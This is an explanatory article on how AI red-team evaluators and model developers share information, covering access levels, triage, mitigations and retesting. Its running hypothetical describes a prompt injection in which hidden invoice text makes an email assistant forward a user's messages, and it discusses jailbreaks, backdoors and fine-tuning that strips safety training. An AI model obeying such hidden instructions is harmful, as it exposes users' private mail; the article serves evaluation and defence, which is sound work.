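# Communication between AI red-team evaluators and model developers

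## Who tests generative AI models and who builds them

A generative AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. Before a company releases a new model, and often for as long as it stays in use, people try to make it fail by coaxing it into giving dangerous instructions, leaking private data or taking actions nobody asked for. This work is called red-teaming. Some red-teamers work for the company that built the model, but many do not, and even those who do may be on a different team from the engineers who can change it. The person who finds a flaw therefore often cannot fix it, and the repair depends on what that person and the engineers tell each other.

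The *developer* is the company or team that trains a model, builds products on it and can change either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines developers more narrowly, as those who train models from scratch or significantly extend what a model can do. This excludes a firm that only puts someone else's model into its own app. Such a firm can change the app, but it has to ask the developer for a change to the model. An *evaluator* is a person or body that tests a model for flaws, dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. A *finding* is a flaw that an evaluator has demonstrated, together with the evidence for it.

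The terms "red team" and "blue team" predate their use in AI, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both in its glossary. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation so that the organisation can improve its defences. The blue team defends against the attack, and a neutral "white team" enforces the rules. In the glossary's second sense, a blue team reviews a customer's network and recommends repairs, often before a red team tests it. In AI, the blue team is whoever can address the problems the red team finds by retraining the model, adjusting its filters or watching for misuse.

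### Red-teaming and its neighbours

To test whether a chatbot will write convincing scam emails, benchmark testers might give every model the same 500 requests and count the refusals. A capability measurement, which specialists call "capability elicitation", estimates how convincing the emails could be at the model's best, which may mean switching off the safeguards. A red team leaves the safeguards on and looks for wording that gets past them. Auditors check whether the company does what it claims to do about scams, so they read its records as well as the model's replies.

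The difference between red-teaming and an audit matters most for communication. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from Wood and Duggan's earlier work on computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may reduce how much information people share about possible vulnerabilities. This seems right, because people who expect to be judged have a reason to keep quiet about the weak spots that a red team most needs to hear about.

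Few people keep to these distinctions, though. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and reported that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Participants also acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red-teaming. The confusion does harm when testers pass a result to someone else. "We red-teamed it and found nothing" means that particular people, given a certain amount of time with a certain version of the model, found nothing. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't rule out weaknesses it didn't find, yet CSET observes that readers often take it as a guarantee.

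The methods do feed one another. In a case study that appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023), a publication of an industry body, Microsoft describes weekly red-teaming sprints whose examples became seeds for large measurement datasets. The sprints were no replacement for measuring at scale. They told Microsoft what to measure, and which mitigations to work on first. (A *mitigation* is a change that removes a flaw or makes it harder to exploit.)

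### Four kinds of evaluator

A developer with an in-house team chooses the work, pays for it and receives the report. Outsiders learn the results only if the company publishes them, usually in a system card, a document on a model's behaviour and risks that often accompanies its release. In-house testers can start early and see things the company would not show outsiders. They may not have "red team" in their job title. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming, including engineers and product managers as well as dedicated red-teamers.

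Paid contractors range from security firms to individual chemists or lawyers recruited for a particular test. The developer pays them, receives their report and largely sets the task, though a good contractor will argue about what to test. Some of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that what they tested depended on the client's needs. OpenAI's announcement of its *Red Teaming Network*, an open call for outside experts, describes a shift over several years from mostly internal testing towards working with a group of these experts.

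A government institute is publicly funded and chooses its own priorities, which tend towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The two mentioned most often are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their reports go to the developer and to their own governments, and the public may see part of them. According to Brundage and colleagues, both institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed before releasing the models. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, notes that no law obliges a company to let outside evaluators in; the European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers do so.

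Independent researchers and nonprofits have the most freedom in principle. A university group that tests a public chatbot chooses its own question, finds a grant and publishes what it likes. To see an unreleased model, the same group needs an agreement with the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe these agreements as almost always confidential and individually negotiated, with the right to publish among the terms. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies, apart from access to their products without paying the full computing cost. It added that this access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public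 received a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Both whoever funds the evaluators and whoever controls their access can shape the work. The kinds of evaluator also overlap, most visibly in the *embedded evaluators* of 2026, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to some of its systems and staff.

### From war games to chatbots

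*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian army tabletop war game of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Feffer and colleagues date the formal American use of "red team" to the 1960s, so Kriegsspiel may be the source of the colours more than of the name.

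The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems and identify what needed repair. Hired groups known as "tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s. Penetration testing grew out of this work. In a penetration test, a company pays experts to break into its systems under agreed rules. The testers rank the weaknesses by severity and recommend fixes, often over several rounds. Brundage and colleagues conclude from this practice that testers can think like attackers without treating the company as an enemy.

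AI companies borrowed the term "red-teaming" from other fields. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and it began recruiting experts to attack GPT-4 that August. A year later, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight language models in a contest co-hosted by the White House. Later that year, a US executive order defined AI red-teaming as a structured search for flaws, often "in collaboration with developers of AI".

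The AI field borrowed the term "red team" loosely. In 2023 CSET pointed out that typing clever prompts into a chatbot is more like stress-testing software than breaking into a network. The idea of a blue team seems to have carried over less well, since Majumdar and colleagues were still recommending in 2025 that a dedicated blue team work with the red team throughout the life of an AI system.

### The path of a finding

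In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release an assistant that reads a user's email, summarises attachments and drafts replies, and hires an outside evaluator for two weeks. The evaluator discovers that a line of white text on a white background in an invoice can make the assistant forward the user's recent messages to a stranger. The seven steps in the process are scoping, access, attack, report, triage, mitigation and retest.

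**Scoping** settles what the tester will test and what will count as a failure. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain that company staff generally choose the first priorities because they have seen the early results and know what the model should be able to do. Outside experts then refine or expand the list. The developer has to tell the tester that the assistant will open attachments from strangers. Otherwise, she may spend her fortnight on the chat window, and the product will be released with the flaw. The tester contributes her knowledge of where an attacker would start. Without guidance, testers short of time can drift towards whatever breaks easily, and Feffer and colleagues found a case in which evaluators kept probing the same risk area for that reason.

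**Access** covers which version of the assistant the evaluator gets and how much of the surrounding system she may see. The developer has to tell her which safeguards are on and warn her before changing anything. Brundage and colleagues caution that a developer may update the model in the middle of a test, which voids the earlier results, or quietly substitute a weaker version when its servers are busy, which leaves her with findings about a model that no customer will use. Access also includes the time allowed for testing. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that it got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, although OpenAI had agreed to five. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary.

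The **attack** itself needs the least conversation, but it needs some. When the assistant stops opening invoices on the third day, the tester needs to ask someone at the company whether the cause is a safeguard or a bug. Otherwise, she may record a crash as a successful defence. She also has to keep count of her attempts. Her hidden line works in 7 out of 20, and only when attachment summaries are switched on.

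According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI usually has its red-teamers report findings in a set format, which commonly includes the exact prompts and outputs, the category of harm, a risk level and notes on how the tester arrived at that level. This detail matters because an attack may not work every time. If one works 35% of the time, an engineer who tries it twice will see it fail both times in about 42% of cases (0.65 × 0.65). If the evaluator sent only a screenshot and the word "critical", the engineer might well close the case as impossible to reproduce.

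**Triage** means sorting findings by urgency and by who should deal with them. Ahmad and colleagues call it a key challenge to determine which examples an existing policy covers and whether they violate it. If no policy applies, the developer has to decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. For example, it may have to decide whether an assistant that obeyed an instruction in an invoice was at fault or did as it was told. The evaluator may have to explain who could exploit the flaw and what the victim would lose. In return, the developer should give her a decision and the reason for it. If the company classifies the finding as "expected behaviour" without telling her, she will go on believing that a repair is under way and will see no reason to object.

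The developer then chooses a **mitigation**. It could train the model to ignore instructions inside attachments, strip out invisible text before the model reads it, or make the assistant ask the user before it forwards anything. A filter for invisible text does nothing about an instruction in ordinary black type, and the evaluator can point this out only if the developer tells her which fix it chose. Someone also has to be responsible for the mitigation, so the questions that Feffer and colleagues drew up for red-teaming exercises include who is in charge of it and how anyone will judge whether it works. Timing also limits the choice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outside evaluators often tested the final version shortly before release, and by then retraining may no longer be practical.

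Red-teamers who tested the speech functions of OpenAI's GPT-4o found the model unintentionally answering in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI says the red-teamers' data informed both a mitigation and an automated test that detects when the model departs from its preset voice.

The **retest** repeats the attack on the repaired system. The developer has to give the evaluator the new version, and she should try variants of her trick as well as the original, since a fix may block only one exact sentence. She should also check that the assistant still summarises honest invoices; Majumdar and colleagues include in this step a check that the fix has caused no new problems. The retest also needs enough attempts. If the hidden line still worked once in 20 attempts on average, a retest of 20 would miss it more than a third of the time.

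This last step is also easy to leave out. After the 2026 review by METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Reuters reports that the organisations said they had not verified the fixes, so outside readers had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

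## Why evaluators and developers work apart

Three groups might catch the flaw in the email assistant before its launch. The outside evaluator has found it, but she can't see which filters the engineers have already tried. The company's own red team can, but its manager wants to launch on Monday. The security department has spent years keeping intruders off the mail server, and nobody there thinks of an invoice as a possible source of instructions to the assistant.

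These divisions have different causes, though they can all look like poor communication. A contract and limited access separate the outside evaluator from the developer. A red team and a blue team in one company could in principle open the same files, so differences in rank and schedule are more likely to keep them apart. AI red teams and cybersecurity red teams developed as separate professions, and may not read each other's reports even when they work in the same building. Giving the outside evaluator full access would not stop the company's managers from overruling the in-house red team, and the security department would still ignore the model.

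### Red and blue teams inside companies

The fullest evidence on what happens inside companies comes from interviews by Ren and colleagues about how organisations affect red-teaming in practice. They recruited people through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and asked the first participants to suggest others. They used two of the 17 interviews to refine the questions. The formal study covered the other 15 participants: six people inside technology companies, two at firms that test other companies' systems, two on government projects and five university researchers.

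Eleven participants in the formal study described red-teaming that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described red-teaming just before public release. If nobody belongs to both groups, together they include every participant. Testing late makes design flaws harder to fix. Early on, engineers can simply change the design, but once the product is finished, fixing the same flaw may mean rebuilding it and missing the launch. Whoever reports the flaw then makes trouble for everyone who has promised a date. Ren and colleagues call the reaction to such reports "organisational resistance".

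Both testers from the outsourcing firms described pressure to let the blue team win. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should do so because it would save a lot of trouble later. The other had worked on weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. It also generated false reports of weather disasters with some entertaining details, which the leadership at first thought might be useful for social media promotion. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop attacking. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. By his account, the defenders could not repair the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture.

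Both men were contractors, so their stories may reflect relations between outside evaluators and their clients as much as those between red and blue teams. A contractor presumably also wants to be hired again, which is a reason to go easy on the client. An engineer who helped test a virtual try-on app for make-up and clothes gives better evidence of the strain inside a company. The app's first results fell short of the standards for release on Apple's App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. She mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

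In one participant's government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Another participant's red team was four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues conclude that red teams are consistently small and blue teams are usually larger. Their participants' red teams had between 4 and 50 people, mostly 15 or fewer, but they report a head count for only one blue team. Blue teams would probably be larger in any case, because they have to defend everything while a red team needs only one way in.

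Seniority looks like the more serious problem. A junior tester who tells seventeen senior engineers that their design is wrong needs a manager's support. The participant who described that project said his boss had implied that the red team should not be so harsh. The same participant's boss wanted the blue team to win, so much of the evidence on pressure comes from one person's experience. But he also reported a success. His red team began to lead the exercises after he proposed using ChatGPT to turn one piece of false information into many versions for the attacks.

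Some tests are too limited to cause disagreement because a list of keywords determines in advance what the testers will look for. One participant worked at a social media platform where a bot writes comments under users' posts. He and his teammates each monitored a different set of keywords, and their discussions stayed within those sets. A risk expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would produce any of them.

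Under this arrangement the two sides hardly need to talk, because one just sends a list and the other returns the hits. The test also misses anything that isn't on the list, such as a bot that politely recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained the thinking behind this kind of compliance. She said regulators were unlikely to single her firm out, so it would aim to be the second least compliant on AI safety. Ren and colleagues call this attitude "organisational mediocracy".

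The sample is small and in some ways unusual. All the participants worked in China, where government agencies had helped compile the risk expert's list, and testers elsewhere may never see such a list. The average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. Participants who recruited one another may have worked in similar places. The interviews also give mostly the testers' side, and the boss who wanted the blue team to win may have had a reason he didn't share with his junior. The interviews are good evidence that such pressure occurs and of how it works, but not of how common it is. The figure of 11 out of 15 is not a reliable estimate for the industry, least of all for the American companies with the most capable models.

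The finding about timing is the one best supported by other sources, since Apollo Research and SecureBio reported outside tests that were late or hurried. Majumdar and colleagues object to late testing on principle. They argue that red-teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out, and that AI companies lose this benefit when they test what they have already built.

### When testers and engineers are close

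Ren and colleagues also found workplaces with hardly any gap between red and blue teams. One in-house red-teamer described a working day of researching new threats, designing and running attacks, writing up the results and suggesting improvements to the relevant departments. Similarly, the engineer with the try-on app and her colleagues divided up the areas to attack, then identified where and how to fix the problems. Ren and colleagues attribute these merged roles partly to limited resources and partly to the constant adaptation that generative AI requires.

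She was also the one who repeated the joke about the product director. Her team both found flaws and worked out the fixes, yet it was still at odds with the person responsible for the product. Merging the red and blue roles may therefore only shift the conflict to one between the merged team and management. It could also tempt evaluators to find fewer flaws, because they would have to repair each one, though the participants did not report this.

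Working closely with developers may also make red-teamers' attacks predictable. One of the university researchers said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs that follow from the training, so they become less creative and attack where the defenders expect. For example, a tester who knew that the engineers had trained the email assistant to resist commands in PDF files might spend her whole week on PDFs and never try a calendar invitation.

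The risk expert on the government chatbot had a different experience, which Ren and colleagues also class as "organisational inertia". His manager told the testers to use their imaginations, assuming that the engineers had already blocked any working strategy documented online. Someone could have checked this by trying a few old attacks or asking the engineers. The testers seem to have suffered from too little contact with the blue team, so this is a poor example of the dangers of familiarity.

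The claim that familiarity narrows attacks rests mainly on one researcher's opinion, and Ren and colleagues did not compare what close and distant testers found. The opinion is plausible, but so, equally, is the opposing argument that an attacker who knows how a defence works can aim at its weakest point.

As remedies, Ren and colleagues suggest bringing in members of the public, who may think of attacks that insiders would not, and using a taxonomy of risks to find blind spots. But they warn that defenders who see the categories first may strengthen the system against exactly those, which puts testers under pressure to invent something new when they should be testing known weaknesses thoroughly. A separate argument for distance, which concerns independence more than imagination, is that evaluators who are close to a developer may judge it too kindly.

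### AI red teams and cybersecurity red teams

In published work, the security department that never considered the invoice is typical of its profession. In 2025 the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a literature review covering 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) summarise the results and argue from them that the two fields should merge. Six of the seven authors had also worked on the review.

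They compared the stages of a test that each set of papers mentions. The main differences were these:

| Stage | What the testers do | 99 AI papers | 69 cybersecurity papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement | Agree the goals, scope and rules with the host | None | Some |
| Scanning | Map the machines, programs and services | None | Some |
| Vulnerability analysis | Work out which weaknesses are worth attacking | None | Some |
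| Exploiting ordinary software | Break in through conventional flaws | None | Some |
| Exploiting an AI component | Make the model itself misbehave | All | None |

In the case of the email assistant, the testers in the AI papers would start by typing prompts, while the cybersecurity testers would map the mail server and look for vulnerabilities. The hidden line does harm only because the surrounding software lets the model forward messages without asking the user. Each team might report its half of the problem as minor.

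Sinha and colleagues describe two communities that work mostly independently, with their own researchers, resources and conferences. Their counts show what people write in papers, which may differ from what teams do. An academic who attacks a public chatbot has no host to agree a scope with, so researchers may have good reason to leave pre-engagement out of an AI paper. OpenAI does settle priorities with its outside red-teamers in advance, as Ahmad and colleagues explained. Every paper on AI red-teaming attacked an AI component, as expected. None of the 69 cybersecurity papers did, which is more telling because companies now build models into a great deal of ordinary software.

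According to a second-hand account of the review in Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct attacks through prompts, and only 8 reported that the researchers had disclosed their findings responsibly. Adversa AI is a security vendor with an interest in making current AI testing look inadequate, so these figures are best treated as provisional. Some researchers may also have told the developer without mentioning it in the paper.

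Professional background can affect what people think red-teaming is. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or use collections of prompts for testing language models. They found that a person's discipline influenced whether they treated the work as exploration or as classification. This could easily cause confusion when evaluators give their results to developers. An evaluator who treats the work as exploration might hand over one long conversation in which the model slowly went wrong, and an engineer who expected a table of harmful and harmless answers may not know what to do with it.

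Sinha and colleagues describe the case against merging AI red-teaming with cybersecurity, which is that AI systems differ in kind from other software and need their own disclosure centres and their own rewards for people who report flaws. On this view, making AI red-teaming follow the cybersecurity model would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. Sinha and colleagues themselves offer some support for this view, noting that AI models fail in ways that people do not predict and often cannot explain afterwards, and that testing for psychological harm requires psychologists.

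They reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether it counts as an AI problem or a software problem, and that parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. This is a strong argument for testing the whole system at once, but a less convincing one for a single profession, since a joint test can employ specialists from both fields.

### Deadlines, measures of success, publicity and secrets

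Release deadlines are the best documented cause of separation. Participants in the study by Ren and colleagues described this pressure first-hand. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier research by Ali and colleagues on people responsible for AI ethics in companies, who struggled to give ethics priority under pressure to launch. Reorganisations also kept breaking up the relationships and shared memory that their work relied on. Reorganisations would affect red-teamers too. For example, a tester who has finally found the engineer who understands the attachment filter loses her best contact when that engineer changes teams.

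The separation may also contribute to deadline pressure. If nobody from the red team takes part in planning a product, nobody will ask for testing time, and the red team will receive the product when it is finished. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development partly for this reason. They expect people to find testers less disruptive while the system is still changing.

Evaluators and developers also measure success differently. In cybersecurity, the red team has a fairly concrete goal, which CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* describes as gaining unauthorised access to a specific target. AI researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the model misbehave. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that some researchers pursue small gains in this rate and neglect the harm that would follow. For example, a researcher can count a prompt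 as a success if it extracts instructions that anyone could find with a web search, while a product manager may see no reason to delay a launch over it.

Drawing on earlier literature, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues add that developers often prioritize reproducible technical results, policy teams regulations and reputation, and users harms from their own lives. These differences can turn personal. Ren and colleagues quote earlier work on red and blue teams, which found that red-teamers generally grade the defenders and that this often leads to blame-shifting, distrust and low morale. Majumdar and colleagues want both sides to treat the exercise as a shared, blame-free inquiry into what could fail. That is sensible but hard to follow if the evaluators' success counts against the developers.

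The difference in goals between evaluators and developers is well documented, mostly in what people say about their work. It is reasonable to infer that this difference keeps the two groups apart. Better evidence would come from comparing whether each group's bonuses and promotions depend on flaws found, flaws fixed or products shipped.

Companies have clear reason to fear bad publicity. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on 28 interviews with people who attack language models, reports that each time a major company released a new model, public exposés appeared within hours. A company that has been through this may hesitate to give a stranger a list of its weak points. Ren and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that reputational risk gives companies strong reasons not to disclose red-teaming results. Two of their academic participants said that red-teamers like them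 often take findings directly to regulators, whose attention companies largely try to avoid.

This evidence shows that developers have a motive to keep evaluators at a distance, but not that any particular developer turned an evaluator away or withheld information because it feared bad press. The same fear could also encourage cooperation, since a company that expects someone to expose a flaw on launch day has a good reason to let a discreet evaluator find it before then. Independent testers, meanwhile, fear that a developer will sue or ban them, which may keep some of them from making contact.

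Trade secrets are the cause with the least direct evidence. Sinha and colleagues list training data, training methods, model designs and model weights (the numbers a model has learned) among the things thieves might steal from an AI company. Developers may therefore limit access, and keep their agreements with evaluators confidential, to protect what they own. But a confidentiality clause could equally protect users' private data, keep a working attack away from criminals, or spare the company embarrassment. A developer that doesn't want to admit it is avoiding embarrassment can say the information is commercially sensitive. Ren and colleagues do not name trade secrets as a cause, and secrecy would not easily explain the distance between red and blue teams in one company, where the testers may already know how the developers trained the model.

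## What developers need to tell evaluators

A developer that lets in an outside evaluator has to decide how much of the model she may use (her *access level*) and how much to explain about it (*context*). An evaluator with a full copy of the email assistant's model might dismiss the hidden line in the invoice as a curiosity if she didn't know that the product can send messages without asking the user. If she had every design document but only a chat window, she could not check whether the design worked. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time as a third factor. They find that none of the three really replaces the others, though good information can partly make up for a short test.

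### Six levels of access

At the lowest level of access, *queries only*, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Testers call this "black-box" access. She usually works through an application programming interface (API), which lets her own software send thousands of requests. With this access, she can test before release whether, for example, an invoice can make the assistant forward someone's mail. Without early access, she would have to wait until customers are exposed.

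*Queries with scores or visible reasoning* let her see how close a failed attack came to working. The scores are the probabilities a language model calculates for each token, or small piece of text, that it might write next. Suppose the hidden line gives the assistant a 2% chance of starting a "forward" command. If she made twenty attempts, there would be about a two-in-three chance that she never saw the command (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and she would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the scores, she can read off the 2% after a single query. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which might show the assistant starting to forward the messages and stopping only because it could not find the address book. She should not trust this reasoning completely, because *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et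 al., 2024) points out that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they reached them.

An evaluator with access to *versions without safeguards* can test whether the model is unable to do something or a safeguard is stopping it. The developer can switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse. CSET suggests that tests of guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. If an attack works in 7 out of 20 attempts with the filters on and 19 out of 20 with them off, the model itself offers almost no resistance to anyone who gets around the filters.

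*Weights and fine-tuning* access lets an evaluator test whether a little extra training (fine-tuning) could bring back behaviour that the developer has trained the model to avoid. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator with the weights can also read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a message. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, they can only collect conversations in which it does or doesn't. If the activations held no trace of whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to please either.

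*Training data, code and logs* help an evaluator investigate where a flaw came from. For example, an assistant may have learned to obey instructions in documents from training examples in which obeying was correct. If so, it will probably obey instructions in calendar invitations too. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) found that researchers without such information often could not draw conclusions from their experiments, because they could show that a model had an ability but not why.

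Finally, *staff* can explain why the company chose the design that failed. Perhaps an engineer proposed that the assistant ask before forwarding anything, but a manager thought customers would find it annoying. The files may not record that conversation. Staff can also tell evaluators the right settings for fine-tuning a model, which can take weeks or months to find.

These levels don't always build on each other. A company could offer interviews with its engineers but withhold the weights. Specialists also label the levels differently. Charnock and colleagues class basic fine-tuning as "grey-box" access, meaning a limited view of the model's internals, while Casper and colleagues list it under "white-box" access, meaning a full view. A report should therefore list what the evaluator could do, since readers learn little from "we had grey-box access" alone.

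### The case against queries alone

Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only query it. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on their guesses. Such tests have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (wordings that get past safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). Evaluators also cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the evaluators' questions can correct the model's answers to them and leave the flaw in place. Even an honest developer learns little from these tests about why a model failed, and may train it on the evaluators' examples without fixing the underlying problem.

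Access to a model's internals removes much of the guesswork from searching for attacks. Evaluators can calculate gradients, which show how to change an input to push the model towards a chosen output. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this calculation on an openly available model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed models. These prompts often look like gibberish, and a person typing plausible requests would be very unlikely to find them.

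*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum an audit needs. They work on models of any design, carry less risk than deeper access, and produce results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. Attacks that alter a model's activations directly have difficulty with this last point, because they may produce failures that no user could trigger. Casper and colleagues themselves accept that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks.

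To learn what researchers need, Bucknall and Trager counted the forms of access used in published safety research and interviewed AI researchers. Querying a model, preferably after fine-tuning it, was enough for many evaluations at the time, but might not be for future models. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access. Bucknall and Trager recommend *structured access*, in which a developer gives trusted outsiders the least access their work requires, through an interface it controls. Their proposed "research API" would offer token scores, fine-tuning and fuller information about the model. It would also keep old versions available and include families of models that differ in one respect, such as size, so that researchers could study the effect of that difference.

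There is good evidence that queries miss flaws. It is much less clear how many more flaws deeper access would reveal in a commercial product, because most of the relevant experiments used open models. Two years after Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access, Charnock and colleagues believed that no outside evaluator had yet piloted full white-box access on a closed model. Three of the people who wrote the earlier paper also worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from wider access.

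### Context

A deeper access level does not tell the evaluator what the product is for or what has already gone wrong with it. The developer of the email assistant would need to supply at least the following:

| Context | What the developer might say | What may go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Accountants will use it on their clients' invoices | She tests private letters |
| System design | It can send mail without asking the user | She reports a dangerous action as an odd reply |
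| Existing safeguards | A filter blocks mail to unknown addresses | She credits the model with the filter's work |
| Known failures | It once obeyed a comment in a spreadsheet | She spends two days rediscovering this |
| Earlier test results | Staff tried 300 attacks, all in English | She tries another 300 in English |
| Changes during the test | Engineers replaced the attachment reader on Wednesday | She adds together results from two systems |
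| Version for release | Customers will get a smaller, cheaper model | Her report describes a different product |

Developers should take particular care to explain the system's design because, as CSET observes, most exercises test a model in isolation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends that evaluators access the system the same way its users do. It also has evaluators ask what risks emerge if the guardrails fail, which is hard to answer without knowing what the guardrails are.

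Casper and colleagues explain that a company's earlier test results let outside evaluators focus on what the company has not tested. The results may also show that the company's testers got a different answer. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, it received an attestation, a formal statement, that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was better than receiving no information, but METR could not use it to judge whether OpenAI's own tests were any good.

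Developers can share most of this context before the test starts, but not the last two items, which a busy company is also most likely to forget. Those items matter more in longer tests because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, a model may change significantly during the 20 working days before its release. A sensible minimum would be for the developer to give every version an identifier, announce each change on the day it happens, and confirm at the end which version customers will receive.

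Charnock and colleagues note that extensive information is less valuable in a short test because evaluators have no time to use it. For a one-week test, two pages of documentation and the name of an engineer who answers questions would probably help evaluators more than a thousand pages.

### Proposals since 2025

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three standard levels of access. Access Level 1 (AL1) includes queries, visible reasoning, a helpful-only version of the model and filters that evaluators can switch off. AL2 adds token scores, basic fine-tuning and the filters' responses. AL3 adds the model's internals, a detailed breakdown of its training data and the full reports of the company's tests. AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 working days, and AL3 gives them more. AL1 might suit a minor update, while AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation. Charnock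 and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies today.

Charnock and colleagues designed the packages to fill a gap in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and they match one package to each. AL1 is supposed to represent what companies already accept, but it overstates current practice, since the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues also relied on public information, so they may have missed better arrangements that companies kept confidential.

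Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025 to set "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. It also recommends sharing, where relevant, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. The fine-tuning rule is good because anyone can check it. The requirement for "enough" access is harder to enforce, since a developer and an evaluator may honestly disagree about what a test needs.

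The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, is more cautious. In a report on its members' practices, it accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise, but it recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the companies.

Draft EU rules would go much further for one evaluator, the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that welcomed the draft, reports that the Commission could demand access to weights, hosting infrastructure and the state of the running system, as well as every level of access that the company's own employees have. A forum post titled *Model access for third-parties* calls this "model access parity" and warns that the gap in access between insiders and outsiders may grow. One advantage of a parity rule is that nobody needs to update a list of access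 types whenever the technology changes. The draft rules would not give university groups or nonprofits the same rights.

### Blind and informed testing

In a *blind test*, the evaluator knows roughly what an outside attacker would know, while in an *informed test*, the developer tells her how the defences work before she attacks them. In both cases, the developer needs to tell her the product's intended use and which version she is testing.

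The main argument for informed testing is that evaluators have less time than attackers. A criminal can study the email assistant for a year, while an evaluator has two weeks, and a description of the filters gives her some of what the criminal would eventually work out. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) calls for red teams to simulate persistent, well-resourced adversaries, who would presumably know something about their target. Informed tests also support stronger conclusions when they fail to find anything. An evaluator who doesn't know about a filter may attack something else and never test it, but if she knows exactly how it works and still can't beat it, the filter is probably good.

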